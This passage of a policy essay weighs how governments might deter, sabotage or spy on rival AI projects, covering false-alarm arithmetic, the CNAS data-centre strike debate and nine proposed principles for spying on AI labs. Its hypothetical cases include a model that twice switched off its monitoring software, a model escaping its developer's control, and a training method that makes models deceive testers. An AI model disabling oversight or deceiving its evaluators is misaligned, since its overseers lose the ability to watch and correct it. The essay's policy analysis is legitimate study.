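Whether they are right about MAIM depends on what governments would do without it. If governments would sabotage one another anyway, agreed limits and regular talks could prevent some mistakes. But if they would otherwise hesitate, a policy of acting on warnings means that errors lead to attacks when they might have led only to a bad report. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney splits the prediction of sabotage into three claims. He gives the first, about what China will expect, a probability of around 70 per cent.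 If the other two were equally likely and all three were independent, the chance of all three being true would be only about a third.

### How often an alarm would be right

To illustrate Arnold's worry, suppose an intelligence service examines 1,000 suspect projects, of which 50 are near a decisive advance. It detects 80 per cent of those 50, which gives 40 correct alarms. It also raises false alarms over 10 per cent of the 950 harmless projects, or 95. Only 40 of its 135 alarms are correct, or about 30 per cent. If it raises false alarms over only 2 per cent of the harmless projects, or 19, then 40 of its 59 alarms are correct, or about 68 per cent.

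The result depends heavily on what share of suspect projects are dangerous, which nobody knows. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, an alarm would be right about 67 per cent of the time if one suspect project in five were near a decisive advance, but less than 8 per cent of the time if only one in 100 were.

There are far fewer than 1,000 frontier laboratories, but an intelligence service would check the same few repeatedly. If it assessed ten harmless projects every month and was wrong 2 per cent of the time, it would raise two or three false alarms a year.

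How certain a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let r be the harm of acting on a false alarm divided by the net good of acting on a true one. Acting does more good than harm on average if the probability that the alarm is right exceeds r/(1 + r). The values of r below are illustrative, and the last column keeps the earlier assumptions that 5 per cent of projects are dangerous and that the service detects 80 per cent of those.

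| Response | r | Certainty needed | Highest acceptable rate of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the rival's government to explain | 0.05 | 5% | 84% |
| Restrict sales of chips | 0.25 | 20% | 17% |
| Sabotage the project secretly | 1 | 50% | 4% |
| Bomb a data centre | 9 | 90% | 0.5% |

An alarm that is right 30 per cent of the time would justify asking questions or restricting exports, but not sabotage. One that is right 68 per cent of the time might justify sabotage, but not bombing.

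If a rival's superintelligence would mean conquest, stopping it would do far more good than the table assumes. That would make r smaller, and even bombing might need only modest certainty. But a strike on a nuclear power could start a catastrophic war even if the alarm was correct, and it might delay the project by only a few months. If the expected harm from the war is greater than the danger averted, no amount of certainty justifies the strike.

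Averages also don't show who suffers from the mistakes. At 30 per cent, seven out of ten acts of sabotage would hit people who were not about to do what the saboteurs feared. A government that takes those people's rights seriously needs more certainty than the threshold in the table.

A service can make its warnings more reliable by waiting for a second, independent source. If that source is equally accurate, both sources will flag 32 of the 50 dangerous projects and about 9.5 of the harmless ones, so a project flagged by both is dangerous 77 per cent of the time. But the service now misses 18 dangerous projects instead of ten. It gains nothing if both reports come from the same informant, or if the rival has planted both.

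### The CNAS proposals

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, released *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. In it, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, considers what the United States might do if it fell behind. He imagines a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. He recommends an exercise in which officials would rehearse a decision to stop China from building AGI, including when and how to act. He also wants the country to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

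Stokes writes that a state which had fallen behind could try sabotage. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and describes missiles and bombs as the most dangerous option and a last resort. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions".

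Stokes recommends an exercise in which agencies such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme steps. He was not calling for air strikes, as the headlines suggested. It is better to set a standard of evidence before an alarm than during one. Officials could also learn from the exercise that no evidence they are likely to get would be good enough.

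Beijing may still see planning for an attack as preparation for one. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". That description of a think tank's report is overheated, but many data centres do serve mostly civilians. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, thought it reckless to strike them over how China might one day use them. TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres, and it's hard to see why it wouldn't be if fear of a rival's AGI is enough to justify a strike.

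Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for extreme measures. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. He also finds that China's AI developers are less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is. If dominance would come slowly or not at all, the United States loses less by waiting for better evidence. Stokes also warns that AGI may not arrive at a distinct, observable moment, which would leave officials unsure when to use the plan they had rehearsed.

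He defends stealing Chinese AGI by pointing to China's alleged thefts from American companies, but a Chinese company that had stolen nothing could still object. Theft would leave the data centres and their staff unharmed, so a country that had truly fallen behind could defend it more easily than bombing. But theft would also create a second copy of a dangerous system.

### Whether racing invites attack

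*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence would also give China and Russia reason to attack the American project before it was finished. Americans who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making other countries' nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent, and that states understand this and put their survival first.

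The project would be reasonably safe only if rivals didn't grasp its importance, didn't know about it, or thought they could still win. If they didn't grasp its importance, they wouldn't be racing. Katzke and Futerman think a project on that scale would be almost impossible to hide. And the United States would have a real chance of losing if rivals were right that they could still win.

They also warn that non-nuclear weapons could make a first strike more likely, because the attacker might hope to keep the war small. Stokes thinks China might not retaliate much against a cyberattack, and the same assumption about a rival could tempt a Chinese planner to launch one.

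Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing at 4 whatever its rival does, and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. Its spies can raise that estimate if they find no secret project. But if the rival discovers that the spies have also prepared to wreck its laboratories, it will probably think the state less likely to hold back.

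Hendrycks and Khoja have similar fears but favor almost the opposite policy. They think wary states will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, so the threat of sabotage could lead to inspections and eventually to an agreement. They may be right, since governments seldom admit inspectors without some pressure. But Katzke and Futerman's conclusion requires less from intelligence services, because good information is enough to check that a rival has kept a promise, while a decision to attack its project requires near certainty and the means to do it.

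In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry resilient. They draw on developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missiles that could survive a first strike let a president wait to find out whether a warning was real. A country that could cope with coming second in AI could likewise wait when it was unsure about an alarm.

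That would be little comfort if the first superintelligence could overcome every defence, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear. If Stokes is right that superintelligence would bring power more slowly, resilience would give a government time to check whether an alarm was real without attacking anybody. A government that doesn't know which of them is right can at least start by strengthening the defences of its power companies and hospitals, which need protecting from ordinary criminals anyway.

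## Principles for spying on AI development

Even a government that has strengthened its power companies and hospitals will want to know what a rival's AI can do. Its intelligence service needs rules for finding out, but hardly anyone has written rules for spying on AI projects. The American *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* cover only how officers use AI in their own work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, proposes that governments gain access to models to evaluate them, "possibly via espionage", but this is one line in a long list of ideas. Anyone who wants rules for spying on AI projects has to adapt those for intelligence work in general.

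### The rules on offer

*Intelligence ethics not an oxymoron*, an article by Omand for CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, sets out tests that he and Phythian borrowed from the ethics of war. Besides just cause, necessity, proportionality and discrimination, Omand wants each operation to have a reasonable prospect of success, so that services don't carry out speculative searches. He also wants the level of approval to rise with the moral risk. In Britain, a minister may have to sign the most intrusive warrants, which a senior judge then reviews. The just cause test is the weak point for AI, because Omand ties it to British law, including its broad ground of economic well-being.

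In *An Ethical Framework for Economic Intelligence* (2024), Bellaby sorts operations by what the government does with the information. He thinks spying to inform leaders is usually acceptable, even during trade talks, provided it doesn't lead to a serious loss for the other country's people. Spying to protect critical infrastructure can also be acceptable, but spying to help an ordinary company rarely is, and secretly destabilising another country's economy never is. He wants officials to ask who would suffer, how much those people depend on what they would lose, how long the harm would last and whether anyone could compensate them. He also wants officials to give foreign civilians as much weight as their own.

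In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*, the philosopher Seumas Miller keeps the principles of necessity, proportionality and discrimination but adds reciprocity, so that what a state may do depends partly on what others do to it. He also insists that national security is narrower than national interest, since seizing a neighbour's land might serve a country's interest without being a matter of its security.

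The most detailed American rules are in Executive Order 14086, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022). It limits electronic collection to 12 aims and requires a civil liberties officer to assess intelligence priorities before they go to the president. But two of the aims could together cover any leading Chinese laboratory. One is to understand threats to global security, including "geographic rivalry", and the other is to understand foreign organisations that pose even a potential threat.

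American intelligence officers also have a professional code, the *Principles of Professional Ethics for the Intelligence Community*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2014. Its seven headings are mission, truth, lawfulness, integrity, stewardship, excellence and diversity. Under lawfulness, it commits officers to obey American law and respect privacy and human rights obligations. The code covers officers' conduct but doesn't help them decide which foreign companies not to spy on.

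Omand, Bellaby, Miller and the executive order all require a legitimate purpose, harm in proportion to the good, and some care for people who have nothing to do with the threat. They differ over approval, which Omand considers essential but Bellaby doesn't include among his tests. Fabre thinks that unauthorised spying can sometimes be right, but that governments have a moral duty to regulate their intelligence services when they can. All of these rules treat what a spy takes as information, so they offer little guidance on what to do with a working stolen model.

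### Nine principles and their tests

An overseer, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee, needs questions it can answer from the service's records. The table lists nine proposed principles for spying on AI projects, with a test for each.

| Principle | Test for an overseer |
|---|---|
| Spy only to protect people from serious harm | Can the service name the suspected harm, the people at risk and the decision its findings could change? |
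| Try open sources and direct questions first | Do the records show what officers read, whom they asked and what they still don't know? |
| Prefer assessment to acquisition | Would a written answer do as well as the file the service wants to copy? |
| Give no secrets to domestic firms | Has anyone who works for a competing developer seen the material? |
| Don't tamper with systems under observation | Has the service changed anything that the model, its tests or its safety controls depend on? |
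| Get extra approval where access could also disrupt | Did a senior official outside the collecting team approve the access, knowing what it could break, and set an end date? |
| Protect whatever the service takes | Can the service account for every copy, and does it guard them better than the owner guards the original? |
| Limit pressure on human sources | Could the source say no and be no worse off than before the approach? |
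| Let outsiders review | Can a reviewer who doesn't answer to the service see all the records and stop the operation? |

The first principle can be hard to apply, because a service can't name a harm it hasn't discovered, and a laboratory's most dangerous results may be ones that nobody outside suspects. But officers can study satellite images and company papers without naming any harm, and those may give them grounds to go further. A general fear of falling behind is not enough, because every government could claim it.

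The second principle is to avoid intruding on people unnecessarily. The 2022 order already directs American agencies to prioritize diplomatic and public sources where these are available and suitable. Its effect depends on how easily an agency can dismiss these alternatives. Miller cites a 2016 report on British bulk surveillance by David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, which found that the alternatives were often "less effective, more dangerous, more resource-intensive, more intrusive or slower". Miller calls this a permissive idea of necessity, since it lets an agency reject an alternative merely because it takes more resources. An agency shouldn't break into a company's network just to avoid assigning five more analysts to read the company's papers.

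A more serious drawback of asking directly is that it can warn the rival to hide the evidence. Diplomats can reduce that risk by asking the same questions of every laboratory at regular meetings, so that no single question reveals a suspicion. If even that would reveal too much, the service should have to explain why in writing.

### Facts about danger and facts about building

Applying the third principle requires distinguishing what a government must know from what it would merely like to know. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) offers a way to do this, though she was discussing disclosure by American companies. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She told a hearing on Chinese theft of American technology that companies must not use fear of theft as an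 excuse to withhold information about risks.

She listed five kinds of information that would be valuable to share:

- results of tests for capabilities and risks
- the goals a developer trains its models to pursue
- the developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are good enough
- how far AI has taken over the developer's own research
- whistleblowers' reports

Details of a model's architecture, training recipes, full datasets and the models themselves are much more sensitive. The two lists hardly overlap, so a company can usually explain how dangerous its model is without explaining how to build it. Not all five need to be public. Toner suggests that companies give results on cyberattacks or biological weapons directly to the government, or let an auditor examine them on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. She also points out that the companies' secrets are already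 at risk while the companies hold them. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how it develops its technology.

Toner's two lists correspond fairly well to the information needed for an assessment (the first) and the information a thief would want (the second). An overseer could let a service collect items on the first list and require much stronger reasons for collecting anything on the second. Disclosure would also make spying harder to justify. If OpenAI published its test results, a Chinese service that broke in to read them would violate the second principle unless it had grounds to think the published results were false.

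One objection to preferring assessment is that a government that steals only test results has to trust the company's own tests. Those tests will sometimes be too poor to rely on, and ministers may then have to decide without certainty, as they usually do. An analyst who has to study a new method to judge a claimed breakthrough can still report a conclusion without explaining how to reproduce the method.

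Toner also wants the FBI and intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation of American models, and whether private emails or memos set out plans for it. This is reasonable, but officers who search a Chinese company's emails for evidence of copying will also find the company's own research, which they would need to keep from the American companies they are trying to protect.

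The fourth principle requires this because most of the harm Bellaby describes comes from passing secrets to a competitor. It also guards against what Miller calls function creep, in which officials use information for purposes other than the one they collected it for. But an absolute ban would sometimes be dangerous. Suppose officers learn that a Chinese training method makes models deceive their testers, and that two American laboratories are about to try the same method. The government should warn the laboratories. It can describe the fault and how to look for it without revealing anything that would make their models more capable, and an overseer should check the wording first.

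### Access, copies and people

An intruder who alters a laboratory's systems could cause the accident the government fears. For example, a company relying on corrupted test results may release a model it would otherwise have held back. The alteration would also make the intruder's own intelligence less reliable. Secret access nearly always changes something, even if only a login record, so the fifth principle covers only changes to what the model, its tests and its safety controls depend on.

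If officers see that a model is about to escape its developer's control, doing nothing would be hard to defend. They should normally warn the developer, who knows the system and can shut it down more safely. If there is no time for that, interfering may be justified, but ministers should decide this separately rather than assume that permission to spy covers it.

Access that could disrupt a laboratory needs extra approval because the target will fear the worst if it finds the intruder, and because American law may not require a presidential finding until someone uses the access. Officials may object that almost any network access could disrupt something, which would make the extra approval a formality, so the rule should apply only where a failure would stop a training run, disable a safety control or cut off customers. Access also needs an end date, because one of the 12 aims in the 2022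 order is improving the agencies' capabilities in support of the other aims, which could justify keeping access because it might be useful one day.

Intelligence services have lost control of dangerous tools before. In 2017 hackers used a technique leaked from the National Security Agency to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted hospitals across England. The American order requires agencies to protect the personal information they collect, but it has no equivalent rule for a stolen model. Strict isolation would limit what officials can do with a copy, but that hardly matters if they only want to test it.

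Omand and Phythian write in *Can Spies Be Ethical?* (Zócalo Public Square) that the best officers feel responsible for their agents and their agents' families, even after the work ends. Under the eighth principle, a service may offer an engineer money, but it may not threaten to expose an affair or have a relative's visa cancelled. Some officers would say that this gives up the best sources in countries where nobody dares to volunteer, and it probably does give up some. Pressure might still be justified against an executive who is knowingly hiding a grave danger, but not against the people who work for him. A service also shouldn't pick out employees by ethnicity, because that brings suspicion on everyone of the same ethnicity.

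Germany's Constitutional Court has given a strong argument for outside review. According to the government's bill revising its foreign intelligence law (Bundesregierung, 2020), the court held that strategic surveillance abroad is proportionate only if it is subject to independent legal control. The court also called for strict conditions before the foreign service passes data to bodies that will act on it. The ruling concerned people's communications, but the same separation would suit spying on AI development, since it keeps those who collect a laboratory's secrets apart from those who want to use them.

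Reviewers may be slow, or too dependent on the service's own experts to challenge it. They would need advisers who understand AI but don't work for a laboratory that could profit from the secrets, and such people are scarce. Reviewers should also consider all the operations against a company together. Miller distinguishes judging single operations from judging a whole programme, and notes that passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. Six small operations, each with a modest purpose, could together reveal how to build a laboratory's best model.

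### When a service finds a dangerous flaw

An intelligence service might learn from a foreign laboratory's test results that a model due for release in a month sometimes recommends fatal drug doses to hospitals, and that the laboratory has misread the evidence. The service could say nothing, perhaps hoping that the rival's reputation suffers.

ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, a 2015 directive, requires an American agency that obtains credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the intended victim or those who protect the victim, even if the victim is a foreigner. The Federation of American Scientists' list of such directives doesn't mark it as withdrawn. The directive covers only deliberate harm, so it doesn't require agencies to warn anyone about a faulty model. But a patient who dies of a wrong dose is harmed just as much when nobody intended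 it, and a warning about a faulty model could save many more people than most murder plots threaten.

The government owes this warning more to the people in danger than to the company. The duty is strongest when the flaw could kill outsiders, the company doesn't know about it, and a warning would probably work. It is weaker when the flaw affects only a weapon. The 2015 directive lets an agency stay silent if the victim is at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, and a government similarly has no duty to help a hostile army repair its targeting software. The exception shouldn't cover a flaw that could start a war by accident, because such a flaw would endanger everyone.

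A government that finds a flaw may prefer to keep quiet so that its own hackers can use it. The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to tell software makers about flaws its agencies find or keep them for spying. If a flaw could cause mass deaths, the officials who would exploit it shouldn't make that decision.

The best reason for a service to stay silent is to protect its source. Fabre imagines an army commander who has broken the enemy's code and learns of an attack that will kill one civilian. If she stops it, the enemy will change its plans and kill five other people the next day. Fabre is inclined to think the commander may let the first attack happen, partly because people in a war know their leaders may be unable to protect everyone. Hospital patients in peacetime don't expect this, so a service needs a stronger reason to leave them in danger.

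A rough calculation can help a service decide whether to give a warning that might expose a source. Suppose a flaw has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and a warning would halve that chance. The warning then saves 50 lives on average. If it has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a source whose later reports would save 100 lives, it loses 20 lives on average, and the service should give it. If the chance of exposure is 60 per cent, the average loss rises to 60 lives, and the service should look for a safer way to warn. This calculation leaves out the danger to the source, to whom the service has made promises. It also gives officers a reason to exaggerate what the source might do later.

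The service can often warn without revealing how it knows. Under the directive, agencies are to prepare a version of the information, called a tearline, that leaves out anything identifying sources and methods, and they may deliver the warning anonymously if nothing else would protect those sources and methods. If an AI model is already on sale, government scientists can also reproduce the flaw through ordinary paid access and report that result. If it isn't, the government can send every major laboratory, including its own, a general notice describing the fault and how to test for it. It could also use the channel for reporting incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September, or ask an independent research institute to raise the matter.

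None of these methods is perfect. A company that receives a well-timed notice may guess that somebody has talked, or suspect a trick to delay its release. A warning that includes a test the company can run doesn't depend on trust. The directive also usefully bars the officer who confirms that a threat is real from waiving the duty to warn. Agencies must also record their reasons for staying silent, and outside reviewers should read them.

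### Checking a reported leap in capability

A Chinese company tells investors that its unreleased model now does most of its research. American officials need to know whether this is true because they are deciding whether to propose urgent talks. The harm they suspect is the loss of control over a rapidly improving system.

Analysts begin with the company's papers, chip purchases and models already on sale. If diplomats then ask about automated research at a regular meeting and get a vague reply, an intelligence service may reasonably ask permission to obtain the model's test results and the company's own figures on how much of its research AI does. Both are on Toner's list of information about risk.

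A manager who worries about the company's haste agrees to supply the figures. He also offers the training recipe, which the officers decline. The figures show that the model carries out most experiments but people still choose nearly all of them, so the claim to investors was exaggerated. The service reports this to ministers but not to American laboratories. If it had entered the company's network to check the claim, it would now give up that access, since it has its answer.

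The records also show that the model twice switched off the software monitoring it. The company noticed only one of these incidents. The service now has a reason to warn the company about the other, but doing so could expose the manager, because only he and a few colleagues have seen both reports. A general notice to all laboratories about this kind of failure would be safer for him. The operation passes all nine tests if he really was free to refuse and reviewers could see the records.

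### Copying weights to test for danger

Suppose Chinese officials have good evidence that an unreleased American model can help people design a deadly virus. Spying to evaluate the model passes the first test more easily than spying for most other purposes, because some of the people at risk are Chinese and a release could be irreversible.

Washington has ignored their request for independent testing, the test results stolen from the company are plainly inadequate, and a release is close, so copying the weights is the only step left. The approval should name the questions the copy is meant to answer and set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, for the scientists to destroy it.

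Many of the scientists best able to test the model work for Chinese companies that compete with its owner, so the service would have to find others. Chinese law doesn't provide for an outside reviewer with the power to stop the operation. An American service that copied a Chinese model might have better reviewers, but those reviewers also couldn't be certain that nobody had made a second copy.

If the tests show that the model is harmless, the scientists should destroy their copy and tell the officials who raised the alarm. If it is dangerous, they should warn the company and give it enough detail to repeat the tests. If the army asks to keep the copy, that is a new operation with a new purpose, and it should have to meet every condition for approval again. Few real proposals would meet all these conditions, and ministers who doubt that they could enforce the destruction date should refuse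 at the outset.

### Stealing a training method to catch up

In the third case, a Chinese laboratory has discovered a way to train models with half the computing power, and American officials want to steal it because their own companies have fallen behind. Stokes wanted the United States to prepare for this kind of theft.

Falling behind isn't a serious harm to people in itself, so the proposal fails the first test as it stands. It also fails the third, because the government wants the method and already knows it works. American companies build the country's leading models, so the method would be of little use unless the government gave it to them, which the fourth principle forbids. Bellaby rejects a similar theft because the gain is unlikely to outweigh the losses of everyone who depended on the victim.

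Officials would have a better argument for stealing the method if the rival's army were using it to build a model for attacking American hospitals. Bellaby allows some harm to innocent people when the threat to critical infrastructure is high and immediate and the other side can absorb the loss. A government laboratory might then use the stolen method to build a defensive system that it never sells. Officials would still have to explain why they couldn't build that system with the methods they already have, since in most cases they could do so by spending more.

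### When the rival ignores the rules

Miller thinks that a state which suffers unjustified spying may spy in return, but only for national security and without doing more harm than it suffered. He places few limits on spying against the governments of hostile authoritarian states. Their private citizens, however, keep their right to privacy, and perhaps need it more because their rulers ignore it. Most of the engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot are private citizens, so although Chinese spying on OpenAI may entitle the United States to spy on China's security ministry, it doesn't make those engineers fair targets.

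Miller describes a second use of reciprocity, in which states answer each violation in kind until all of them find it better to stop. He would start with democracies that already have privacy laws. The Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries, would form one group, and other democracies, such as those in the European Union, would form another. Each group would promise the other's citizens the protections it gives its own. For AI, they could agree to share test results and not to steal from one another's laboratories. Such a pact would be worth having because similar economies have good reason to spy on each other.

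Reciprocity is weaker between the United States and China. Suppose that each year of mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side, and that one successful theft is worth 2. If the victim always discovers the theft and ends the restraint for good, stealing is a net loss for a side that expects the rivalry to last more than two years. If victims discover only one theft in ten, that threshold rises to 20 years. Thefts of model weights are hard to detect, and many officials expect the decisive period in AI to be short, so fear of retaliation alone probably won't prevent such thefts.

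Domestic safeguards don't depend on a rival's conduct, so a British judge can refuse a warrant whatever China does. But governments can weaken these safeguards. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American surveillance, and left it without a quorum. Germany was rewriting its intelligence law again in 2026. BDI's *Stellungnahme RefE Gesetz zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), the German industry federation's comment on the draft, includes a section on spelling out economic threats in the foreign intelligence service's mandate. Companies have an interest in such changes, and legislators should make sure that intelligence agencies don't end up spying for the companies they are meant to protect.

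Rival services can also reach unannounced understandings. In the 1980s the CIA and the KGB used a private line, the Gavrilov channel, for matters they didn't want to raise in public. Washington and Beijing could use something similar to agree not to tamper with the safety controls of each other's models. Both would benefit even if they kept stealing from each other, because an accident in either country could hurt the other. Violations would be hard to prove, but neither country has much to gain from committing them.

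Publicity works best on governments that care what their own voters think. Omand notes in the CREST article that Britain had to admit its intelligence services hack computers before it could regulate the practice by law. A minister approving an operation against an AI laboratory could ask whether she would be willing to defend it in Parliament if it became public. Exposing a rival's operations can embarrass the rival too, but may also harden attitudes and reveal how the victim found out.

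Some of the nine principles are worth keeping even if the rival keeps none. A state protects its own people when it leaves safety controls alone, guards what it takes and has outsiders check its work. Its moral reasons to spare civilian engineers still apply when another country behaves badly. The ban on stealing to help domestic firms is harder to keep alone, because those firms may lose sales to foreign competitors whose government steals for them. The state can help its firms openly by paying for research or better security, without taking anything from a company that has done nothing wrong.
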